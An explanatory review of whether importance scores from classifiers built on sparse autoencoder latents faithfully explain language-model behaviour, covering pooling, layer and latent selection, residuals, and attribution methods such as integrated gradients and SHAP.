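# Do importance scores from classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features explain model behaviour?

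## What such an explanation claims, and when it is faithful

A large language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to be high on several unrelated kinds of text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate neural network that re-expresses the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero at any given word. Many of these features respond to something a person can name. For example, *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) mentions one for Arabic text and one for citations in scientific papers.

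Researchers and companies train small classifiers on such features, for instance to sort prompts into harmful and harmless or to predict whether a language model's answer is wrong. Because the features have names and the classifier has a weight for each, its decisions seem to come with explanations. For example, a film review might be "rated positive because the praise latent fired". "Latent" is the usual word for one feature of an SAE, and "fired" means that its value was above zero. Such explanations are easy to produce and believe but harder to verify, partly because they combine claims about two different networks.

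### From text to explanation

The language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers computes an activation vector $x$ for every token. An SAE works on the vectors from one chosen layer. Its encoder turns $x$ into latent activations, and its decoder turns those back into an approximation of $x$. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define the two steps as

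$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero, and in newer designs small positive ones too. Each entry $f_i(x)$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's decoder direction $d_i$. The reconstruction is $b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$, where only a few activations are nonzero. The SAEs that McDougall and colleagues released for Google's Gemma 3 models have between 16,000 and a million latents, with roughly 10 to 150 active per token. McDougall and colleagues prefer "latent" to "feature" because "feature" also means a concept that the language model supposedly represents, and a learned direction may not match one.

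Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an early paper on the method, trained their SAEs to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The squared difference penalises poor reconstruction, the sum of the latent activations discourages having many latents active, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The objective does not include human concepts, class labels or the text the language model goes on to write, so researchers have to test whether a latent matches a concept.

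A text has many tokens and therefore many vectors of latent activations, while the classifier needs one vector per text. Pooling supplies it, usually by taking each latent's maximum over all tokens, $h_i = \max_t f_i(x_t)$, or its value at the last token. The classifier is often a logistic regression, which computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad s = b + \sum_i \beta_i h_i$$

where $p$ is the probability of the class label and the weights $\beta_i$ come from labelled examples. An importance score then says how much each latent contributed. In the simplest version it is the product $\beta_i h_i$: a latent with weight 0.4 and activation 3 adds 1.2 to $s$, which multiplies the odds of "positive" by about 3.3. Other scores measure the contribution against a reference input, such as the average text.

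So far the latent has only an index number. To describe it, researchers show another language model snippets on which the latent is strongly active, weakly active or inactive, and ask for a short phrase that fits. They usually test the phrase by asking a language model to predict from the phrase alone where the latent will be active.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, combine these steps to detect machine-written text. They apply SAEs at four layers of Gemma 2 2B, pool by maximum, discard latents whose descriptions predict their activations poorly, and fit a logistic regression to the rest. They explain a verdict by listing the latents that contributed most to it. In their data on academic peer reviews, one latent described as "the word 'thorough'" fired in 9,606 human reviews and 79,708 machine-written ones. An explanation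 might then be that a review looks machine-written because the "thorough" latent fired.

### Three claims in one sentence

Anyone who says that a review was "rated positive because the praise latent fired" asserts three things, which need separate evidence.

The *classifier claim* is that the classifier would have given the review a lower score if this latent had been off and everything else unchanged. One can check this by changing a single entry in the classifier's input and recomputing the output, without running the language model.

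The *description claim* is that the latent stands for praise. Peng and colleagues call a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, so the latent should fire on praise and not elsewhere. This can be checked on text that includes praise in unusual wording and near misses such as sarcasm. Looking only at the snippets where the latent fires most strongly doesn't test both conditions, and descriptions often turn out too broad.

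The *language-model claim* is that the language model itself uses the latent for the behaviour being explained. Evidence for this must come from intervening on the model. Ablation sets the latent's activation to zero or to its mean and then continues the model's run, while steering adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction. If the behaviour does not change, that counts against the claim. Testing the claim also requires a behaviour to measure, and a plain language model does not rate reviews. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a sentiment classifier on latents from the small language model GPT-2. As a stand-in for rating reviews, they measured how strongly GPT-2 favours "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They treat importance scores as descriptions of a fixed classifier and use interventions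 to study GPT-2.

The claims come apart because the classifier sits beside the language model and not inside it. It receives a copy of the activations and sends nothing back. A latent earns a weight by correlating with the labels in some dataset, whether or not the later layers of the language model depend on it. Any one of the claims can be true while the other two are false:

- Only the classifier claim holds: the "praise" latent really fires on exclamation marks, which happen to be common in the positive training reviews, and ablating it leaves GPT-2's next word as it was.
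- Only the description claim holds: the latent fires on praise and on nothing else, but the classifier has put its weight on a near-duplicate, and no later layer depends on the latent.
- Only the language-model claim holds: ablating the latent stops GPT-2 from writing "wonderful", but the latent fires before adjectives of every kind, and its weight in the classifier is zero.

These examples are invented, but published cases come close. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, study latents that predict when Gemma 3 will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. They point out that a latent can be more active on wrong answers while its decoder direction has almost no component along the difference between the right and the wrong answer. Such a latent helps predict errors but does not directly push the model towards either option. It could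 still have an indirect effect through later layers, which is why they go on to intervene.

A latent can also have a plausible label and no effect on the behaviour. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) examines what makes a Gemma model reply with a question. Latents labelled "user choices" and "unclear or undetermined" had no effect, while the latents that did have an effect produced the first word of the reply. The labels came from an automatic tool and the paper includes them only as illustration, so the case is an example of the gap between a latent's label and its effect, but does not measure that gap.

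Evidence for the language-model claim can also come from experiments that don't use a classifier. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives one worked example of the right kind of evidence. It traces stray Chinese text in an English answer to a strongly active Chinese-language latent, and suppressing that latent removed the Chinese.

Cunningham and colleagues tested what activates a latent separately from how it affects the output. By counting tokens, they found that one latent fired almost only on apostrophes. When they ablated it, the main effect was a lower score for "s" as the next token. So "apostrophe" describes what activates this latent, but not its main effect on the output, which is to promote the "s" in words like "let's". A single short description will often cover one of these roles and miss the other.

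### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind a model's output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, because a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off than a judge with no explanation.

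They also show why helping users doesn't make an explanation faithful. A system could highlight random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would soon perform better with it because they would learn to trust answers with highlighted content words, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

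The opposite case, an explanation that is faithful but implausible, is often more valuable. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Their method, LIME, explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around it. LIME gave the word "Posting" as a reason for a prediction. This explanation sounded absurd because the classifier was bad and relied on a word unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

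Suppose we explain that an SAE classifier rated a review positive because it contains praise. This explanation is very plausible, but all of its plausibility comes from the word "praise", which another language model wrote to describe a feature. The classifier did not use that word in its calculation.

For numerical scores, faithfulness has a more exact meaning. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) require that increasing a feature raise the output if its score is positive and lower it if its score is negative, and that the size of the score reflect the size of the effect. A linear classifier can meet both requirements everywhere, but other classifiers cannot. For example, if a classifier applies the logistic function to $x^2$, moving $x$ from −0.5 to 0 lowers the output from 0.56 to 0.5, while moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises it to 0.73, so no single sign for $x$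 is right over the whole range. A score for a neural-network classifier is therefore at best faithful near a particular input.

Matching a model's outputs does not make an explanation faithful either. Potyka and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that gives low scores to everyone from an ethnic group whose members mostly have low incomes. A simple model that uses only income could imitate it closely, and anyone who took the imitation as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the original ignores ethnicity. Similarly, one version of Dugan and colleagues' detector uses latents from a network already fine-tuned to spot machine-written text, and performs about as well as that network on most measures. That similar performance does not show that the network itself relies on the latents with the largest weights.

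Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be faithful on every input, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. This standard is sensible here, provided one also specifies which network the explanation is supposed to be faithful to.

### What a readable classifier settles

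The usual argument for logistic regression or a small decision tree is that it is interpretable by design, so people can read how it works without a second method to infer it. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights some words over others. Researchers treated attention as a ready-made explanation until later work cast doubt on it.

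When the classifier is a logistic regression on latents, the claim about the classifier holds. The classifier computes its output from the sum $b + \sum_i \beta_i h_i$, so the contributions are exact. But there may be too many of them to follow. Xie and Al-Moubayed's GPT-2 sentiment classifier has about 1,400 non-zero weights, and Ribeiro and colleagues had already noted that nobody can follow a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of features contribute. The latents left out of a top-five list may together contribute more than the five listed.

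The form of the classifier is irrelevant to the other two claims. The classifier attaches each weight to an index number, so it supports "because latent 20,417 fired" exactly as well as "because the praise latent fired". For example, the toxicity detector in *Qwen-Scope* flags a text if any of a few chosen latents fires on any token. This rule is easy to read, and one can trace every flag to a latent, a layer and a token. The Qwen Team did not need to know what any of the latents meant to build the detector, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, exceeds 0.90 for English.

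An analyst could save the language model's activations to disk, delete the model, and still fit the regression, read the regression weights and compute every importance score. These numbers therefore cannot show what the model would have done with a latent missing. Because the latents come from the model's own internal states, the classifier does show that the information can be read at that layer, but not whether later layers use it.

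### Who gives such explanations, and what they need

Which of these claims matter depends on what the classifier is for. Some classifiers flag content. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to recognise prompts related to bioweapons. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes SAE classifiers that look for personal data in the traffic of Rakuten's AI agents. A moderator who has to justify a flag needs the classifier claim and the description claim to be true. The language-model claim hardly matters, because the model is only used to process other people's text.

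Auditing a dataset requires even less of an explanation. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics, and that pushed their classifier strongly towards "harmless". In their synthetic data, the latent was active in 10–15% of examples, most of them harmless. The explanation was faithful to the classifier and exposed an accident of the training data. Peng and colleagues add that once a latent suggests a concept, one can label the texts for that concept directly and stop using the activations. An unreliable latent then matters less, because the labels will show whether the pattern is real.

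The language-model claim becomes hard to avoid in error detection. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that lists each latent with its error rate, and asked test users to find the latents that correlate with a text classifier's mistakes. A correlation is enough to decide which answers to recheck. But repairing the model by suppressing a latent relies on the language-model claim, which has to be tested by intervening on the latent.

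## Building the classifier: choices that limit what its scores can mean

An importance score can describe only the inputs a classifier receives and the target it learns to predict. Whoever builds the classifier fixes both before computing any scores, through choices often treated as engineering details, such as how to pool the tokens or which labels to train on.

Most of these choices already appear in an early study from 2024, the bioweapons classifier of Bricken and colleagues. They trained logistic regressions on latents and compared them with raw-activation probes, which are logistic regressions trained directly on the language model's activations. The training prompts were synthetic, and the team tested both kinds of classifier on further synthetic datasets and on one labelled "human". They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

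### One value per latent

Maximum pooling makes the classifier's output easier to explain, because one can trace each contribution to the token where the latent was most active and show a moderator that passage. Last-token pooling keeps only the latents active at the final token, after the language model has processed the whole text. These latents may summarise the text, but they can't be traced to a particular passage.

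Maximum pooling also gives the classifier many more latents to choose from. In Bricken and colleagues' data, about a hundred times as many were active per prompt. The latent classifier did better with maximum pooling on every synthetic dataset, but better with last-token pooling on the "human" one. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the extra latents let the classifier overfit to the synthetic prompts. If so, some latents got their weights from accidental patterns in the training data, and an explanation would present those patterns as reasons. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which studies descriptions rather than classifiers, reports a related problem in Gemma 3 27B. Its measure saturated near 1.0 under maximum pooling, and only last-token values cleanly separated the test conditions from their baselines.

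The better method depends partly on where the language model keeps the information. For a Google DeepMind progress report on negative results with SAEs, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Maximum pooling was generally best, but reading the marker that closes the user's turn worked almost as well. The researchers think the model gathers information about the prompt at that marker.

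Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, sum each latent's activations over all tokens, which makes the scores harder to interpret. A latent with activation 0.05 on each of 200 tokens gets a total of 10, more than a latent that reaches 6 on one decisive word and is inactive elsewhere. As a result, latents that barely activate can make large contributions in long texts.

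The classifier in *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) monitors an AI agent and predicts, before each step, whether the step requires an external tool such as a data lookup. Tatsat and Shater average the activation vectors of the last 32 tokens and pass the average through the SAE. Because the encoder is non-linear, this differs from encoding each token and averaging the latents. A latent that fires strongly on one token can stay off when that token's vector is averaged with 31 others. However, the latents' descriptions come from text in which they fired on individual tokens, so the descriptions may not fit what the same latents respond to in an average.

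### Which SAE and which layer

SAEs for the same language model differ in width (the number of latents) and in the average number of latents active per token (L0). Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that width hardly mattered for accuracy across 113 datasets, while SAEs with a higher L0 made better classifiers. Gallifant and colleagues found that classifier performance fell as width increased on their safety tasks, most steeply when they kept the activations continuous. Neither result supports choosing a very wide SAE for accuracy, but width does affect how narrow each latent is, and therefore what its description can cover.

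The finding about L0 is a problem for anyone who wants explanations. Smith and colleagues measured how well descriptions of latents predict where they fire, and the descriptions became less accurate as L0 rose for nearly all the SAE designs they tested. They also found that latents active on more than a tenth of tokens often seemed uninterpretable. So a builder who chooses an SAE only for classifier accuracy may end up with the one whose latents are hardest to describe.

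The text used to train the SAE also determines which concepts get a latent. Bricken and colleagues improved their results on all but the "human" dataset by training the SAE on extra biology text. If the language model had learned from text with "Human" and "Assistant" tags, they also had to include those tags in the data for the SAE and the classifier. After Smith and colleagues further trained their SAEs on chat conversations, the best single latent detected harmful intent considerably better.

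Gallifant and colleagues usually got their highest scores from the model's middle layers. Tatsat and Shater combined latents from several layers and found the tool signal mostly in the later ones. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, 13 of the 20 top latents came from the last of the six layers they read. An explanation drawn from one layer therefore cannot show whether the same information was available, perhaps in clearer form, at another.

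### Continuous or on/off values

A builder can also replace each pooled activation with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. In a logistic regression, each latent then contributes either its weight or nothing, which makes the explanation very simple. But an "insult" latent then contributes the same amount for a text with one mild insult as for a text full of violent abuse, if both activations exceed the threshold.

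The meaning of "on" depends on how the activations were pooled. Gallifant and colleagues sum each latent's activations across tokens and apply a threshold of 1, so a latent can count as on after firing strongly once or faintly on many tokens. In their tests this worked about as well as the best alternative, which kept only the strongest latents at each token. Kantamneni and colleagues applied the same threshold after maximum pooling and got worse results than with continuous values. Thresholding may work better with sums than with maxima, but the two studies also used different datasets and ways of selecting latents.

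### Selecting latents and fitting the classifier

With tens of thousands of latents and perhaps a thousand labelled examples, most builders reduce the number of latents first. Kantamneni and colleagues rank them by the difference in average activation between the two classes,

$$\left|\;\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j\in T_1} h_{j,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j\in T_0} h_{j,i}\;\right|$$

where $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the training texts with and without the class label and $h_{j,i}$ is the value of latent $i$ on text $j$. They keep the top 16 for a classifier that is easy to read, or the top 128 for accuracy. Accuracy rose with the number of latents on almost every dataset, so short explanations usually came from weaker classifiers.

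This step determines which latents an explanation can mention. Gallifant and colleagues compared the 20 latents ranked highest by this difference with the 20 that mattered most in a regression on all latents. The two lists differed, and their overlap disappeared with more training data. For toxicity classifiers trained in different languages, the overlap between the top 20 latents was often only 0.06 to 0.26, where 1 means identical. Anyone claiming that certain latents are the model's toxicity latents therefore needs to state the selection method and the dataset.

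Selection can also inflate the reported accuracy if it uses the classifier's test examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes repeating the selection within each training fold of the cross-validation, which avoids this problem. It also includes a useful control, a classifier built on 20 randomly chosen active latents.

The usual next step is logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The latents with nonzero weights form a convenient list, although the choice among similar latents can be unstable. The list may still be long: Tatsat and Shater's tool classifier used 200 latents for GPT-OSS 20B and 2,000 for Gemma 3 27B. They set the top-ranked latents to zero in the classifier's input and recomputed its output for ten steps per model. Removing ten latents reversed four of the ten decisions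 for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 reversed only one for Gemma. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a top-ten list could explain a good part of the GPT-OSS classifier and very little of the Gemma one.

A decision tree is easier to follow. Bricken and colleagues show a simplified tree with three latents, all related to dangerous pathogens, whose thresholds are so close to zero that each branch effectively depends only on whether its latent fired. Their trees were less accurate than logistic regression, but trees trained on latents outperformed those trained on raw activations, probably because a tree splits on one input at a time and a single entry of a raw activation vector rarely means anything by itself.

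A small neural network can learn how latents combine, for example that a latent for chemicals matters only when a latent for instructions is also active. The network then has no single weight for the chemicals latent, so any explanation depends on a score computed afterwards. Kantamneni and colleagues tried neural networks only on raw activations and used logistic regression for every classifier built on latents.

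### What the classifier learns to predict

Most of these classifiers learn from labels that people or a dataset's creators assigned. Smith and colleagues labelled a prompt "harmful" according to the user's intent, whether or not the language model refused it. We can use such a classifier to identify which latents help to recognise harmful prompts, but not which latents make the model refuse, because the training labels don't record refusals.

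One commenter on their report argued that this target is also unfair to SAEs. Suppose the model has its own concept of harmful intent, which correlates at 0.98 with the benchmark's version, and an SAE latent captures it. A raw-activation probe will learn the benchmark's version and score higher, even though the latent describes the model better. The commenter suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. That target is more relevant if the aim is to explain the model's behaviour.

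Tatsat and Shater's study shows how easily what a model will do can be confused with what it should do. They describe their classifier as a monitor of whether the model is preparing to call a tool, but its labels come from the correct next action in the dataset, and GPT-OSS often failed to act correctly. In one test it made no tool call on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the classifier flagged about three quarters of those failures. The classifier is therefore useful for detecting missed tool calls, but the latents behind those flags indicated that a step needed a tool even though the model then called none. Several of the top latents for GPT-OSS have descriptions such as "numbers and numerical data", which sound like properties of the task. Tatsat and Shater state that their ablations concern the classifier's output and that showing control over the model's actions would require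 interventions while the model generates text.

Training a classifier to predict the model's own behaviour helps, but it doesn't establish that the importance scores explain that behaviour. Gallifant and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether the chat version of Gemma 2 9B would answer a question correctly. Latents from Gemma 2 2B predicted this nearly as well as the 9B model's own latents, and sometimes better. Nothing inside the 2B model can affect the 9B model's answer, so the 2B latents must reflect properties of the question that make an error likely. The 9B model's own latents may predict errors for the same reason.

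### What the latents reveal about the dataset

Latent classifiers have been most convincing as a way to find mistakes in labelled data. The best-known case is a latent for academic formatting that pushed Bricken and colleagues' classifier towards "harmless". They noticed the latent because of its large negative weight, then exposed an accidental correlation in the data by counting how often it fired in each dataset and on which class.

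They then set the latent to zero on every example and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on all but two of the synthetic datasets and stayed about the same on the "human" dataset. The drop suggests that several test sets had the same flaw as the training set, in which case keeping the bad latent raises ordinary held-out accuracy. Retraining is also a different test from changing one entry in the existing classifier, because the retrained classifier can use other latents to partly make up for the missing one. Input changes suggested by this latent also changed the output of the raw-activation probe, which had evidently learned the same correlation.

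Smith and colleagues similarly found that one of the latents that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, so only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before running their main comparison, and doubt that they would have noticed the problem with raw-activation probes alone.

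Kantamneni and colleagues found several such faults. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a latent that fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation separated the classes with an AUC of 0.82. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and the classifiers read only the last token, where this difference appeared. On three news-topic tasks, a single latent described as responding to mathematical or programming notation reached an AUC of about 0.99, which they attribute to differences in text length.

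Their most interesting case is CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA labels as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from CoLA's label on 25% of 1,000 sentences. On those disputed sentences, the single latent matched the vote most often, followed by a regression on 128 latents and then a probe on raw activations. The regression and the probe had both learned some of the wrong labels. The single latent was less affected because the SAE was trained without the labels.

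The researchers later found much the same faults with simpler methods. A raw-activation probe trained on CoLA also picked out mislabelled sentences. When they ran the human-or-ChatGPT probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the study's two first authors, adds that the work was still considerably easier with latents, which already had descriptions and example texts. It also predicts that the simpler method will fail when the misleading cue is only the second or third most important, because a probe yields one direction while an SAE yields many.

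### What the latents leave out

An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly. The residual, $r = x - \hat{x}$, contains everything the latents fail to capture. When Bricken and colleagues' latent classifier was less accurate than the raw-activation probe, they closed the gap by training a separate logistic regression on the residual and passing its predicted probability to the main classifier as an extra input alongside the latents.

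They also trained a classifier on the residual alone, and it performed about as well as those trained on the latents or the raw activations. This is surprising because if the latents had captured everything relevant to the label, a classifier trained on the residual would have performed at chance.

Bricken and colleagues did not investigate further, but they suggest a cause in the way the SAE was trained. The L1 penalty on latent activations makes them smaller than they should be. Take the simplest case, an activation vector $x = a\,d$ that consists of one latent's direction $d$, of length 1, with strength $a$. The SAE's training objective becomes

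$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. The residual is then $(\lambda/2)\,d$ whenever the latent is active, so it holds a faint copy of the latent that a linear classifier can detect. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the latent stays off and the residual contains the whole signal. Newer SAE designs avoid this penalty, so their residuals may hold less, but something still gets lost. Smith and colleagues, who used a newer design, found that probes on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ generally did slightly worse than probes on $x$.

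The performance lost by training a classifier on latents instead of raw activations can vary within one model. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, studied a network that predicts protein structure. In the part that processes the protein's sequence, a classifier on all latents reached about 97% of the raw-activation probe's F1 score. In the part that generates atomic coordinates, it reached about 82%. Single latents did much worse. For strands, a common structural element, the best latent had an F1 score of 0.51, compared with the probe's 0.82.

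Adding the residual gives the classifier one input that has no name. The explanation has to list its contribution as "other information in the activations", or the listed contributions will not add up to the classifier's score. Leaving the residual out means every input can be named, but the explanation then covers only the part of the model's information that the SAE captured. The language model may still represent a concept even if no latent for it fires.

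### Whether latents improve the classifier

The encoder computes the latents from the activations, so the latents cannot hold more information about the label than the activations do. A classifier trained on the latents could still perform better, because the encoder's threshold gives a linear classifier access to non-linear functions of the activations, and using a small set of meaningful latents might reduce overfitting.

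Bricken and colleagues concluded that latent classifiers may carry over better than raw-activation probes to unfamiliar formats, though they still called raw activations a strong baseline. Their strongest evidence was a synthetic dataset translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into base64, an encoding of text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The latent classifier reached an AUC of 0.96 on this dataset, against 0.90 for the raw-activation probe, a wider gap than on the untranslated version.

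Kantamneni and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale, with Gemma 2 9B and a replication on Llama 3.1 8B. They imagined a practitioner who has five kinds of classifier for raw activations and picks whichever does best on validation data. They then added latent classifiers to the options and checked whether the picked method did better on the test data. Choosing on validation data prevents SAEs from looking better by luck, as they might if one compared many of them on the test set and reported the best. With ample, balanced data, the practitioner picked a latent classifier on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding latent classifiers didn't improve performance with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. Validation results mislead when labels are wrong or the test data differ from the training data, so for those cases they compared the two kinds of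 classifier directly, and again found no advantage for latents.

A latent may not carry over between languages. In one of their examples, a latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

They also offer an explanation for the earlier positive result. Bricken and colleagues had applied maximum pooling to raw activations as well as to latents, but the maximum of a single raw entry means little. A fairer competitor learns which tokens to read:

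$$\text{score} = \sum_t w_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here the vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ is an ordinary linear probe. When the latent and raw-activation classifiers both used only the last token, the latent classifiers did better on 2.2% of datasets. Maximum pooling for the latents raised this to 19.6% in a sample of 60 datasets, and using the method above for the raw activations reduced it to 8.7%.

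Gallifant and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion, with F1 scores of 0.85–0.90 for on/off latents against 0.80–0.85 for raw activations in multilingual toxicity detection. But their raw-activation probe read only the last token, while the latents came from the whole text. The gap is also much smaller in their detailed results, where the best layer for the base version of Gemma 2 9B gave 0.794 with latents and 0.792 without. The raw-activation baseline is the most obvious weakness in the positive result. However, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against blaming the whole disagreement on the baseline, since the two studies also differ in models, data, selection of latents and classifiers.

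Smith and colleagues found that classifiers built on a handful of latents were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training but lost accuracy on new kinds of prompt, where the team had expected latents to help most. The raw-activation probe did well on both. This and other disappointing results led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

The researcher Sam Marks replied that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce classifiers that generalise better, because that depends on whether the task reduces to a few of those concepts. He would rather test whether people can improve a classifier by reading the descriptions and excluding latents that should not matter. A member of the DeepMind team answered that a clear gap still counts against SAEs, since it suggests that they missed a concept that a simple probe could find. Both points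 seem right, but Marks's is more useful for explanations, because a slightly less accurate classifier can still be worth having if its descriptions let someone catch a bad latent. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a version of his test, using a language model to judge the descriptions. On two of three tasks, dropping the latents that the model ranked as less relevant raised the AUC on changed test data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the AUC had fallen because of the change in the data.

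Work from 2026 has not overturned the negative results. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that latents and raw activations tied at 92.21% average accuracy across eight text datasets. The new SAE design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beats older ones on one benchmark but only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. In Tatsat and Shater's tool-use data, raw-activation probes scored higher than latents, with 81.8% against 75.3% for GPT-OSS and 81.0% against 71.4% for Gemma. On a second benchmark, without retraining, latents did better for GPT-OSS and worse for Gemma.

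Tatsat and Shater keep the latent classifier despite its lower accuracy, because an auditor can inspect its latents. That is a reasonable trade if the latent classifier also makes the decisions. If an organisation let the more accurate raw-activation probe decide and showed the latent classifier's reasons alongside, those reasons would come from a different classifier than the one that decided. In Tatsat and Shater's data, the latent classifier was wrong on about a quarter of the steps, and not necessarily the same steps that the probe got wrong.

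## Importance scores: what each one measures

Four importance scores are common for classifiers built on latents: the classifier's weight, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values (SHAP). Even when calculated correctly, they can rank the same latents differently for the same text because they measure different things.

### Four scores

All four scores concern the logit $s(h)$, the classifier's output for the pooled activations $h$ before the logistic function turns it into a probability.

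In a logistic regression, the weight $\beta_i$ is the change in the logit when latent $i$ rises by one unit. It is the same for every text, even when the latent is off, and it depends on the latent's scale. If one latent usually fires at 0.5 and another at 20, the first needs forty times the weight to have the same effect, so a ranking by weight favours latents with small activations. In a neural network, the gradient $\partial s/\partial h_i$ measures the same kind of change near one particular input.

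Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the activation:

$$h_i\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_i}$$

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows why multiplying the gradient by the input matters, using a model of an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients show that an extra dollar adds more to the final capital in the second investment. But if the investor put 1,000 dollars into the first and 10 into the second, the first accounts for 1,050 dollars of the final capital and the second for only 100. Gradient times input compares each latent with zero. Comparing it with another reference input $r$ means replacing $h_i$ with $h_i - r_i$.

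A gradient describes the classifier only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at $x = 1$. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, and $x$ gets no credit for a rise that it caused entirely. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input:

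$$\text{IG}_i = (h_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(r + \alpha(h-r)\big)}{\partial h_i}\,d\alpha$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, these scores add up to $s(h) - s(r)$. Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Start at the reference input, switch the latents to their actual values one at a time in random order, and note how much each switch changes the logit. A latent's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

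$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ latents, and $v(S)$ is the logit when the latents in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. The fraction is the probability that exactly the latents in $S$ come before latent $i$. These scores also add up to $s(h) - s(r)$.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP with a different $v(S)$, the model's average output given the values of the features in $S$. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several definitions of $v(S)$ and show that they can give very different results, particularly when features are correlated. A paper that reports SHAP values without saying which definition it used has therefore not fully described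 its method.

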